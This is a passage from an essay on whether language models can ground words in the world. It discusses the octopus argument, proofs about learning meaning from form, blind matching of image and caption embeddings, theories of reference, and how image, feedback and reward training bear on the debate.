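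Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a general intention to speak as others do is not enough, because it doesn't settle which kind of bat someone means. They also mention the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of a person who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark. That person is no longer using the name for the emperor.

Researchers could use the aardvark example to look for a lightweight intention. They could tell a model that a friend has an aardvark called Napoleon, then ask it to continue a conversation about Napoleon's bath. If the model follows the community's use of a name unless someone has given the name a new use, its activations should contain a state that marks which use applies. Switching that state should make the model write about the emperor instead, and the same switch should work for other names and pets. These results would be good evidence that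 the model has an implicit intention, for anyone who defines such intentions by what internal states do. Someone who thinks that intending requires consciousness could accept the results and still deny that the model intends anything.

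## Can text alone connect words to the things they refer to?

The word "coconut" refers to a fruit, but a text-only model processes only the word. Bender and Koller conclude that the model can't learn what the word refers to. Part of this conclusion is about whether text contains enough information to work out which word goes with which thing, which researchers can study with proofs and experiments. The rest is about what reference is. Even if a model had an internal state that corresponded perfectly to coconuts, we would still need to know what makes that state *about* coconuts.

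### What assertions can teach

Bender and Koller accepted that unit tests might teach a learner something about the meaning of code. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much a learner could get from such evidence at best. They imagined an assertion oracle, a source that tells the learner whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. With $v(e \mid c)$ for the value of expression $e$ in context $c$, the oracle computes

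$$O(e, e' \mid c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v(e \mid c) = v(e' \mid c) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The oracle never reveals the value itself. It is an idealised version of ordinary text, in which programmers mostly write tests that pass and other people mostly write sentences they believe. A reader of "This cat is the cat that Mary owns", for example, learns that two descriptions refer to the same animal.

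The learner has to turn each expression into a representation using a finite number of queries to the oracle. A second program, without access to the oracle, then compares two representations and decides whether their expressions have the same value in a given context. If it is always right, the learner has emulated the meaning of the language.

This is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as sums do. To represent 2+6, the learner goes through a fixed list of all possible strings, starting with 0, 1 and 2, and uses the oracle to check whether each one equals 2+6. The first match is 8, so the learner represents 2+6 by the position of 8 in the list. It represents 4+4 by the same position, so the second program only has to check that the positions match. The search always ends because the list contains 2+6 itself.

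The learner can now tell which sums are equal, but it can't connect 8 to the number of arms on an octopus. The oracle would give the same answers if the numerals stood for houses along a road and "+6" meant walking six houses further. Merrill and colleagues extend the result from equality to other relations, such as entailment, but these are also relations between expressions. They accept that if an expression's meaning depends on which object in the world it refers to, an ungrounded system can't understand that meaning in a direct sense.

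Their negative result is about expressions whose value changes with the context. Consider this program:

```
def leq():
    return 500 < M
print(leq())
```

Here M is a secret number, the same throughout the language, and it may be infinite. The other number varies from program to program. The learner can ask whether `leq()` has the same value as `True` in the programs that contain 500, 10,000 and 1,000,000. If M is infinite, the answer will be yes each time, but it would also be yes if M were 1,000,001. The learner would then produce the same representations for both languages, and they would be wrong for one of them, because in the program that contains 1,000,001, `leq()` is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,000,001. However many numbers the learner asks about, M could be finite but larger than all of them.

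Merrill and colleagues take this to strengthen Bender and Koller's case, but the learner would fail even if it weren't restricted to form. Someone who could run the programs and read what they print would see "True" every time and be just as stuck. No finite number of examples can settle a question about infinitely many cases, even for a learner with eyes and hands. The standard is also very strict, since a single mistake in any context counts as failure. If no program contained a number above a million, the learner could find out all it needed to know about M with about twenty questions, by halving the range each time.

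Merrill and colleagues expect meaning to be harder to learn from text alone in English than in code, because what a word such as "that" refers to can depend on surroundings the text leaves out. They don't claim to have proved anything about English.

### Matching words to pictures

A text-only learner can find out a lot about how words relate to each other. This would help it connect words to things if the things were related in the same pattern.

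Suppose a learner has worked out from text how similar "coconut", "mango" and "rope" are in their use. It also has three piles of photographs, A, B and C, and can tell how similar the piles look. Nobody has told it which word goes with which pile. These are the similarities, on a scale from 0 to 1 (the figures are invented):

| Words | Similarity | Piles | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| coconut, mango | 0.8 | A, C | 0.7 |
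| coconut, rope | 0.5 | B, C | 0.4 |
| mango, rope | 0.1 | A, B | 0.2 |

There are six ways to assign the words to the piles. For each one, the learner compares the similarity of every two words with the similarity of their piles, squares the differences and adds them up. If coconut is C, mango is A and rope is B, the total is

$$(0.8 - 0.7)^2 + (0.5 - 0.4)^2 + (0.1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.03$$

The totals for the other five assignments range from 0.19 to 0.73. The first assignment fits best because it matches "coconut", the only word with a fairly strong link to both other words, to C, the only pile with a fairly strong link to both other piles.

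The words could instead be "hand", "left" and "right", and the piles could be pictures of hands, arrows pointing left and arrows pointing right. If "left" and "right" are equally similar to "hand", and the two piles of arrows look equally similar to the pile of hands, swapping the two piles of arrows doesn't change the total, so the learner has no basis for choosing between the two assignments, however long it computes.

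More words might break the tie, because many texts mention that most people write with their right hand, and photographs show most people writing with the same hand. But if someone had printed every photograph as a mirror image, the learner would match "right" with left hands, and its total would be as low as before.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried this kind of matching with real models. They took photographs of ten kinds of thing, including cats, dogs and aeroplanes, ran them through an image model, and averaged the resulting lists of numbers for each kind. They did the same with short descriptions and a language model. They then looked for the assignment $\pi$ that minimised

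$$\sum_{i,j} \ell\left(X_{ij},\, Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)$$

where $X_{ij}$ is the similarity of kinds $i$ and $j$ in the image model, $Y$ contains the similarities in the language model, and $\ell$ measures how much two similarities differ. Ten kinds allow 3,628,800 assignments, few enough for a computer to find the best one with certainty.

A random assignment gets 10% right on average. The most successful image model, DINOv2, learned from images without captions. It got 80% right on one collection of photographs and 100% on another with the same ten kinds. The search had to find the best assignment, because merely good ones were often hardly more accurate than chance.

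In these tests, people had already sorted the photographs into kinds. When Schnaus and colleagues had a program group the photographs by appearance instead, the best pair of models labeled 51.1% of them correctly. With a different language model, the figure was 37.3%.

They also tried larger problems, drawn from collections of 100 kinds, and accurately matched some sets of up to about 40 kinds. But they chose those sets by checking where the two models' similarities agreed, which requires knowing the right answers. So these results show that some large sets of words and pictures have matching structure, but they don't show that a learner could discover which ones.

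### From kinds of thing to single captions

Matching a caption to one particular photograph is much harder than matching a word to a kind of thing. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, do it in two stages. First, they group the photographs and the captions into 30 clusters each and match the clusters by their similarities, as in the coconut example. They repeat this on different samples. In the second stage, they rotate one model's space onto the other's, pair individual items that land close together, and use those pairs to improve the rotation.

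Error here is the share of captions that end up closer to a photograph than its true caption does, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average error over 21 pairs of models was 0.154, which means that in a collection of 1,000 captions, about 150 wrong ones would rank ahead of the right one. A model trained on 400 million captioned images had an error of 0.0006.

The method still worked when the photographs came from one dataset and the captions from another, although the error rose to 0.236. This rules out the possibility that the method was merely recovering a hidden pairing between two halves of one dataset. The method also improved on the earlier picture-labelling result, from 37.3% to 69.1% with the same two models.

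Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, reduced the error much further by using several models together. They ran all the image models on the same photographs and combined the results into one space, then did the same with the text models and the captions. They then looked for a match between the two combined spaces, which resembled each other more closely than the spaces of any single image model and text model. The error was above 0.05 in 68 of 105 runs with the one-pair-at-a-time method, but in none with the combined spaces. The table compares their blind matches with matches fitted on true pairs.

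| Material | Error without pairs | Error with true pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs and captions | 0.0099 | 0.0036 |
| English and Chinese sentences | 0.0018 | 0.0015 |
| Radiology images and captions | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Molecules and descriptions | 0.524 | 0.056 |

On radiology images and molecules, the blind match was no better than chance. The matches fitted on true pairs show that a usable link existed. But judged by similarity structure, the blind method's wrong match scored better than the right one, so a more thorough search would not have helped.

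According to Schnaus and colleagues, nobody can yet reliably tell from unpaired data alone whether two spaces are similar enough to match. Yin and colleagues partly solve this by checking whether other pairs of models support the same matches. This check correctly flagged the radiology and molecule results, but a threshold that worked for one dataset rejected 13 of 20 good matches on another.

### How much structure do text and images share?

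These experiments build on the work of Huh and colleagues, who argued that text and image models become more alike. Their main evidence was that the two types of model often agree on which items in a collection are most similar to a given one. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with larger collections. A text model and an image model agreed on 13.5% of the ten items most similar to a given one in a collection of 1,024 captioned images, but on only 0.8% in a collection of 15 million.

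If a small collection contains only a few cars, those will be the nearest neighbours of any other car in both the image model and the text model. In a very large collection, the image model's nearest neighbours are cars photographed in the same pose, while the text model's are captions about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and images share broad categories but not fine detail. Two image models kept agreeing with each other as the collection grew, so its size alone doesn't explain why the image and text models agreed less.

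Researchers disagree about whether better language models still align more closely with image models. Koepke and colleagues found that they no longer do, but Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, report that they still do if the captions are clean and informative. Some of the disagreement may come from the measurements. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that language models vary in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene, and that correcting for this changes which models seem closest to images. Koepke's and Herbst's groups agree that text and image models are still much less alike than two models of the same type.

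This undermines the assumption behind Bender and Koller's experiment with unconnected photos, that nothing in the two collections could link them. A system with only a coarse link would still fail their test, though. It might tell dogs from aeroplanes, but counting the jumping dogs in a picture requires detail that blind matching tends to lose.

The text in these experiments was also unusually helpful, because people wrote the captions to describe pictures and much of the text on the web doesn't describe anything visible. Some of the text models also had extra training to place sentences with related meanings close together, which goes beyond predicting strings.

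More importantly, a text-only model never has the photographs, and the researchers do the matching from outside it. Michael's octopus had to come ashore and ask A for examples of "light" and "warm". The matching experiments suggest that the octopus could sometimes match words to things without A's examples, just by looking around the island. They don't show that its words already referred to anything while it was underwater.

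### Information and function

Even a perfect match would not settle what the lists of numbers inside a language model are about, because a map of one town can also fit another town with the same layout. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how these numbers could be about anything in the world, independently of how people interpret them.

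Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding. A model or a mind might connect "coconut" to sensory or motor representations (how a coconut looks, how to crack one), to other words such as "palm" and "milk", or to a store of knowledge such as an encyclopedia. Speakers might also adjust to each other until they use the word the same way. Mollo and Millière argue that none of these four is enough, since they either link representations to one another or assume that the representations already have content. They argue that the fifth kind, referential grounding, is the one that matters because it connects the word to coconuts themselves. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees but argues that they haven't solved the problem.

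Their solution has two conditions. The state must carry information about the thing, and selection by evolution or training must have given it the function of carrying that information. The second condition is needed because a state can carry information that is irrelevant to what it represents. For example, a doctor can learn from both a heart's pumping and its thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, since hearts evolved because pumping blood helped animals.

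The condition helps decide whether the activations of the imaginary bus-stop model are about the town or about the lists it was trained on, which all contained a misprint that put Ferry Road on the wrong side of the river. Training rewarded the model for predicting the lists, and the lists mostly match the town, so one could say that training selected the activations for tracking both. But the lists and the town differ on Ferry Road. If the activations had put it on its true side, the model would have predicted the lists less well, and training would have corrected the activations. Training on text alone therefore favours the lists wherever they differ from the town.

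Suppose residents ask the model for directions and rate its answers, and the developers adjust the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. An answer that sends people to the wrong side of the river will get a low rating. Over time, this training would select activations that produce correct answers about Ferry Road. On Mollo and Millière's account, those activations would have the function of tracking the town. This is roughly why they think language models trained on human feedback can achieve referential grounding, even if they have never processed an image. They also allow that some models can achieve it in limited domains without such feedback.

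But raters don't always reward true answers. A resident who has never been to Ferry Road may give a high rating to any answer that sounds confident. Training would then select states for producing answers that raters like, and these states would track the facts about the town only where the raters knew them. So the account needs evidence of what the feedback rewarded on each topic.

This evidence is difficult to get from a finished model. In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) distinguish whether a mechanism contributes to success now from whether training retained it *because* of that contribution. They tried their method on a simple agent that follows commands in a grid world, and on word vectors. In both cases, switching the mechanism off showed that it contributed to performance, but they had no evidence about why training had kept it. To find out,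 researchers would need to experiment with the training itself. For example, they could train a second copy of the bus model with ratings that depended only on politeness, and check whether it still learned the right side for Ferry Road.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a different objection and questions what we gain by establishing referential grounding if it isn't evidence of understanding. Mollo and Millière say they are not arguing that language models understand anything. So they could be right about reference without contradicting Bender and Koller, who define understanding as retrieving a speaker's communicative intent.

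### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen hold that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the model. "Peano" refers to the mathematician because a chain of uses leads back to him, and speakers who pick up the name from others join that chain and so refer to him too. This is their answer to the objection that form alone can't determine what a word refers to. In a passage that Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote, they write that a language model's inputs are not just forms but "forms with particular histories of meaningful use".

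This account handles the cases that matching by similarity could not. "Left" refers to left because English speakers have used it that way, even if nothing in the structure of the text distinguishes it from "right". The account also answers Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument about English\*, the imaginary language with the same statistics as English. A model trained on English and one trained on English\* might be identical inside, but their words would refer to different things because the words came from different communities.

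Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a speaker must intend to use the word as the community does. A real parrot raises another problem, which doesn't depend on intentions. If it learned to say "Peano" from a mathematician, it acquired the word from a community in which the word refers to Peano. If this is enough for the parrot to refer to him, then reference requires very little, and showing that language models can refer is little evidence that they are *more* than parrots. If it isn't enough, Mandelkern and Linzen need to say what else joining a linguistic community involves, and that may well depend on what happens inside the speaker.

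As Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe it, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's version of the view includes something internal to the speaker, a mental file of information that the speaker associates with a name. On this version, the name refers to the dominant source of that information. For example, someone who wrongly believes that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete might later add to her file that he was Italian. If most of the information in her file comes from Peano, the name refers to him, even though the first entry is false.

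Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a language model has nothing to put in such a file, because it stores only information about tokens. They add that not every effect represents its cause, which is right, since sunburn doesn't represent the sun. But their claim that the model stores only information about tokens is doubtful, because the features for Texas that led Claude to answer "Austin" look like stored information about states and their capitals. The two sides disagree about whether this counts as a file about Texas or about the word "Texas".

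Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald make a more modest comparison, between a language model and a photocopier. A photocopy of *Silent Spring* has meaning, although the photocopier intends nothing, because Rachel Carson's book had meaning and the machine preserved it. A language model's output might inherit meaning from its training text in a similar way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a copier preserves meaning only because it leaves the text more or less unchanged, whereas a language model writes new sentences. In their view, the model's output depends on the statistics of its training text, not on what that text meant. Lederman and Mahowald could reply that a new sentence inherits the meanings of its words and the grammar that combines them. But this reply works only if the model uses the words in roughly the way its sources did, a condition that a copier doesn't have to meet.

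### Meaning as a role among concepts

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill argue that meaning is mainly internal. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's summary, they hold that a word's meaning depends on the role its concept plays in thinking, and that language models can learn such roles from the relations between words.

Logical words are the easiest case. Someone who accepts "it is raining" and "it is Tuesday" can infer "it is raining and it is Tuesday", and someone who accepts the longer sentence can infer either part. On this view, a person who makes these inferences means *and* by "and", and the word doesn't have to be connected to any object in the world. The same would apply to a language model that made these inferences.

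Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that many things follow the same pattern. If two switches on a single wire control a lamp, the lamp lights only when the first *and* the second are on. The switches don't express the concept of conjunction, so following the pattern can't be enough to express it. In their view, "and" means conjunction only if it joins sentences that already have meaning, and they have argued that a model's sentences don't.

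This is a good objection to a theory that considers one word at a time, but a weaker one if the theory considers all of a word's connections together, since a pair of switches has no equivalent of "or", "because" or "Tuesday". But a larger network of roles doesn't solve the problem of symmetry. If "left" and "right" had exactly mirrored roles in a model's reasoning, nothing about those roles would determine which word meant left. People mean different things by the two words, so something besides roles must contribute to reference. Piantadosi and Hill could accept this and say that reference is only one part of meaning, and that language models have learned much of the rest.

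Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist, extends this idea to all expressions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye report that he argues words are arranged in nearly the same way inside language models for different languages, and that this arrangement closely resembles the arrangement of what people perceive and of physical space. A word's position among other words would then correspond to a thing's position among other things. The successful matches between photographs and captions are some of the best evidence for this view. The view also explains how a model could learn about the world from text, since people talk about the same world and their words therefore fall into similar patterns.

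The radiology results show that reference involves more than this fit, because the blind method scored a wrong match between captions and scans above the right one. If words referred to whatever fitted them best, the captions would be about the wrong scans, and a radiologist who wrote "fracture" might have been referring to a healthy lung.

Søgaard could reasonably blame the models or the method, since even the match fitted on true pairs was poor, and a richer body of text might fit the right scans better. But when we call the match wrong, we rely on some fact other than fit about what the captions refer to, such as which scan the radiologist was looking at. So the fit between text and world is good evidence of what words refer to, but it doesn't seem to be what makes them refer to those things.

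### What an activation could show on each theory

Suppose researchers find a state in a text-only model that is active whenever a text is about coconuts, even if the text never uses the word "coconut". Suppose also that replacing it with the corresponding state for mangos makes the model write about mangos. How much we can conclude about reference from this depends on which theory of reference we accept.

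| What makes the state or word about coconuts | What the finding contributes | What else researchers would need |
|---|---|---|
| Its role among the model's other concepts | Potentially decisive | More of the same: how the state interacts with those for palms, milk and so on |
| The fit between the model's structure and the world's | Half of the comparison | Measurements of actual coconuts and other things, or of pictures of them |
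| Information plus a history of selection | Evidence that the state carries information and that the model uses it | Evidence of what training rewarded |
| The word's history in a community | Almost nothing, unless the speaker must also intend to follow the community's use | The origin of the training text |

On the last theory, the model's "coconut" refers to coconuts if the people who wrote the training text used the word for the fruit. A researcher who wanted to check this would therefore do better to read some of that text.

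## Does the argument apply to models trained on more than text?

ChatGPT and its rivals fall outside both papers' definitions of a language model. Bender and Koller use the term only for systems trained solely to predict strings, and write that their arguments "do not apply" to systems that then learn a task such as answering questions about a text. Bender and colleagues also define a language model by the task of predicting strings, and the models they name, such as BERT, GPT-3 and Google's Switch-C, all learned from text. Companies first train current chatbots to predict text too, but then train them further with images, people's ratings, rewards for correct answers and practice with software tools.

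Most people now use the term "language model" more broadly than the 2020 argument does. In their textbook, van Duijn and colleagues use "LLM" to include models that also process images and commands to tools. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses "large language models" for machines that generate text, which classifies them by what they produce rather than how they learned. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, Bender said in a lecture that when chatbots' output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared them to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. A critic who uses ChatGPT as a counterexample to the 2020 argument has therefore overlooked its narrower definition, but Bender's later remarks encourage that mistake.

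### What current models add

Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from form plus other data, "to the extent that the communicative intent is represented in that data". Their examples include photos, listeners' eye movements and records of whether a conversation succeeded. The table applies their condition to what developers now add to training text.

| Addition | Does it go beyond form? | What it could connect words to |
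|---|---|---|
| Photos with captions | Yes | How things look |
| Recordings of speech | Only partly, because speech is itself form | Tone of voice, background noises |
| People's ratings of answers | Yes | What readers want |
| Rewards for correct answers | Yes if a program runs the model's code, hardly if it compares strings | What code does |
| Tools and actions | Only if developers train on the results | Files, websites and other software |

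Ratings and rewards change what the training is for. Training on text reduces

$$-\sum_k \log p(t_k \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{k-1})$$

where $t_k$ is the token that someone actually wrote at position $k$. Training on rewards increases

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\,r(x, y)\,\right]$$

which is the average reward $r$ for the answers $y$ that the model itself writes in response to a prompt $x$. The reward is a number from outside the text, so what the model can learn from it depends on where the number comes from.

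Human choices are one source of training data other than text. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes how people rank a model's answers and developers train a second network to predict the rankings, then use its scores as rewards. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so a million choices carry at most about 125 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. That may still be enough to matter, since Michael's octopus needed only a few examples on the beach. What the choices are about matters more than how many there are. Someone who asked how to open a coconut may choose the answer that reads better, or may try both methods on a coconut and choose the one that works better. The choice carries information about coconuts only in the second case. In both cases it carries some information about what the person wanted, which a photo of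 a coconut does not.

Rewards for correct answers vary in a similar way. In mathematics, a program can compare two strings, the model's answer and a stored one. In programming, it can run the model's code and check what happens. The reward then depends on what the code does, which is information that Bender and Koller withheld in their Java thought experiment by giving the model only code. After training on such rewards, "just by chance" is also a poor description of the model's correct answers, because the developers have adjusted the weights to produce them.

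Tools let a model act and get feedback from the world. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a model that deletes a file and then can't open it, which is feedback about the words "file" and "delete". They think this weakens the premise of the octopus argument, because the octopus could only listen to the cable. But they add that the feedback reaches the model mostly as text. A chatbot that ordered a coconut online, for example, would get back only a confirmation message. They also say that the feedback changes the weights only if developers train the model further on records of such episodes.

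### "A very thin way"

In 2026 Bender allowed that models trained on both images and text may meet the 2020 definition of meaning, in a very thin way. The 2020 paper's condition suggests why the link would be thin. Suppose an owner posts a photo of their muddy spaniel with the caption "Guess who found the pond". A model trained on many such pairs could learn what spaniels and mud look like. The photo doesn't show why the owner posted it, or that "guess" is not a serious request.

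Even a thin link changes the argument, though. If a model has some access to meaning, we can't settle how much it has with an argument about what is impossible in principle.

According to van Duijn and colleagues, early models that processed both images and text struggled with relations as basic as "left of" and "under". A large 2026 study found that many of the known problems persist. A model can also get better at questions about pictures without making much use of the pictures. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) trained versions of Qwen by rewarding them for solving problems that came with images. On 4,239 new problems, the score rose by 0.204 on a scale from 0 to 1. When every image was replaced with plain grey, in both training and the test, the score still rose by 0.149, almost three-quarters as much.

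The same study had a task on which two other families of models scored exactly zero without images. On that task, training on real images accounted for a gain of 0.160, compared with 0.002 for training on grey ones. On another collection of images, four versions of the training did not improve performance on the task. So images can teach a model to use what it sees, but we can't assume they have just because the training data included them.

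*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues almost the reverse, that grounding may not need sensory data at all. Researchers can map a text model's representations onto an image model's and retrieve the right visual concepts, which the paper says undermines the octopus argument. But the match is coarser than the paper suggests, and it doesn't establish whether the text model's own states are about anything people see.

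Mitchell's distinction between a language model and a larger AI system concerns additions outside the model. If a chatbot passes "three plus five" to a calculator, the correct answer is little evidence about the model. But training on images, ratings and rewards changes the model's own weights. A chatbot trained on these is not a language model in the 2020 paper's sense even with every tool switched off, though it is then one in Mitchell's sense. Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, by a defender of the 2021 paper, makes a concession similar to Mitchell's, preferring "stochastic flocks" to the parrot image for systems that act through agents.

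### Models that reason in writing

Kempt and Lavie think that the parrot metaphor was right about earlier language models but doesn't fit reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering. Asked for 17 × 24, such a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and add the two to get 408. It can use the 340 in a later step and go back if a step looks wrong, whereas a parrot doesn't learn anything from what it has just said. Kempt and Lavie conclude that imitating the steps of human reasoning can itself be a way of reasoning, even if the model doesn't understand the concepts involved.

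They also worry that people who think of these systems as parrots may underestimate them, and so be more exposed to their risks and less inclined to demand regulation. That is a reason to choose a different metaphor, but it doesn't affect whether the original description was true.

Their first argument counts against the part of the parrot passage that describes a system combining forms "according to probabilistic information about how they combine". Training on rewards shifts the model's probabilities towards whatever earned a reward, so they no longer estimate how a text found on the web would continue. A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* similarly says that the description seems correct for models with only their initial training and stops applying after that.

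On meaning, however, Kempt and Lavie side with Bender and Koller. They attribute the models' brittleness to a lack of grounding and common sense, and they accept that the models reason without understanding. In support, they repeat the common view that language models have no internal "map of the world", but that is hard to maintain as a general claim after the experiments on Othello and on stories. They also cite work by Jacob Pfau and colleagues in which models did as well with meaningless filler tokens as with written steps. The written steps therefore don't always produce the answer, so researchers who want to know how a model reached it also have to look at its activations.

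### Bears and sums

Bender and Koller tested two of their predictions on GPT-2. In December 2019, they gave a version with 774 million weights the start of a story in which Robinson, chased by a bear and holding only sticks, asks a survivalist what to do. They printed the first five continuations. In one, the survivalist tells Robinson to punch the bear with a stick, run to the store, and later give the bear all the sticks. In another, the advice is "#YouCanDoIt". When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, he recommended hugging the bear and dying. They concluded that GPT-2 had learned which actions tend to be mentioned with bears and sticks, but gave useless advice because it did not know what the words meant.

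Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

The arithmetic prediction was wrong. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text. In May 2020, two months before the conference where Bender and Koller presented their paper, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after a few examples in the prompt. GPT-2's training task therefore did not cause its failure, since a larger model trained on the same task succeeded. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, by 2026 models were reasoning at the level of human experts in competition and research mathematics, although their training involved far more than text prediction.

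In 2020, Bender and Koller introduced the arithmetic test as one that requires interpreting language "into an external world", the world of arithmetic. They could now reply that numerals are strings, so arithmetic needs only form, but then they would have to give up the claim that it tested meaning. They could also point out that language models seem to do arithmetic with a patchwork of narrow rules instead of the method children learn at school, but their prediction was about getting the right answer.

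The bear example is harder to judge. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but they may have learned it from hiking websites. Bender and Koller meant the example to require connecting words to actual sticks and an actual bear, and a reply on a screen can't show whether a model has made that connection.

Their most general prediction was that a system trained only on form would fail a "sufficiently sensitive test". Researchers have found many tests that models fail in strange ways. In one study that van Duijn and colleagues describe, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was unlikely. In another, models correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to produce one, which a person who could give the definition would not do. Later reasoning models do much better on tasks like the cipher, though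 the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy.

Current chatbots don't cleanly test the 2020 argument, because they were trained on more than form. If a chatbot passes, Bender and Koller can credit the ratings, images or rewards used in its training, and if it fails, training on form alone can't be the cause. The same difficulty appears in a 2026 study by Zimmerman and colleagues, who gave models invented languages. Qwen did far better on the hardest language than Llama, the only model in the study trained purely to predict strings.

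Llama may have had the same capacity as Qwen despite that result. A model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Van Duijn and colleagues warn against confusing a capacity with its use on one occasion. They note that a model that can't answer a test in the required format may still give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Activations are also useful here because researchers can examine them without requiring the model to hold a conversation.

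### Which models should researchers study?

The original argument is about base models, which are trained only to predict text. The maps in Llama 2 are therefore relevant evidence, as is Kwon's finding that, in models without chat training, a probe could detect what a sender wants. The features for Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku are not relevant unless researchers find similar ones in a base model. Small networks such as Othello-GPT are the cleanest case because researchers choose every string in the training data, but there is little outside those strings for them to refer to.

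Someone might object that even a base checkpoint has not learned from form alone, because much of its training text records what people saw and did. The web contains many captions such as "A brown dog leaps for a frisbee", programs followed by their output, and forum threads in which one person asks how to fix a tap, another explains, and the first reports that it worked.

But all of it reaches the model as strings, so the model gets the caption without the photo and the thanks without the tap. Bender and Koller claim that no number of strings is enough, so their claim covers a model trained on these. If a defender replies that captions and thanks count as grounding, then ordinary text contains what the 2020 paper said it lacked, and the argument no longer applies to any model trained on the web.

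A more serious problem is that newer base checkpoints can pick up some of the effects of human feedback without having received any. The web now contains a great deal of text written by chatbots, and ratings and rewards have shaped that text. Developers may also mix questions and model answers into the last part of the initial training. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing a model whose makers have published its training text, as OLMo's have, or one that finished training before ChatGPT appeared.

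Researchers could learn most by comparing saved copies of one model from before and after each new kind of training. Suppose they look for a state that tracks whether one thing is under another, and change it to test whether the model uses it. If the copy trained only on text already has the state and uses it, text was enough to produce it. If the state appears only after training on images, and not in a copy trained on grey rectangles instead, the model got it from the images. The same comparison would work for models that learn by acting. According to van Duijn and colleagues, nobody has yet tested whether learning by acting changes a model's representations.
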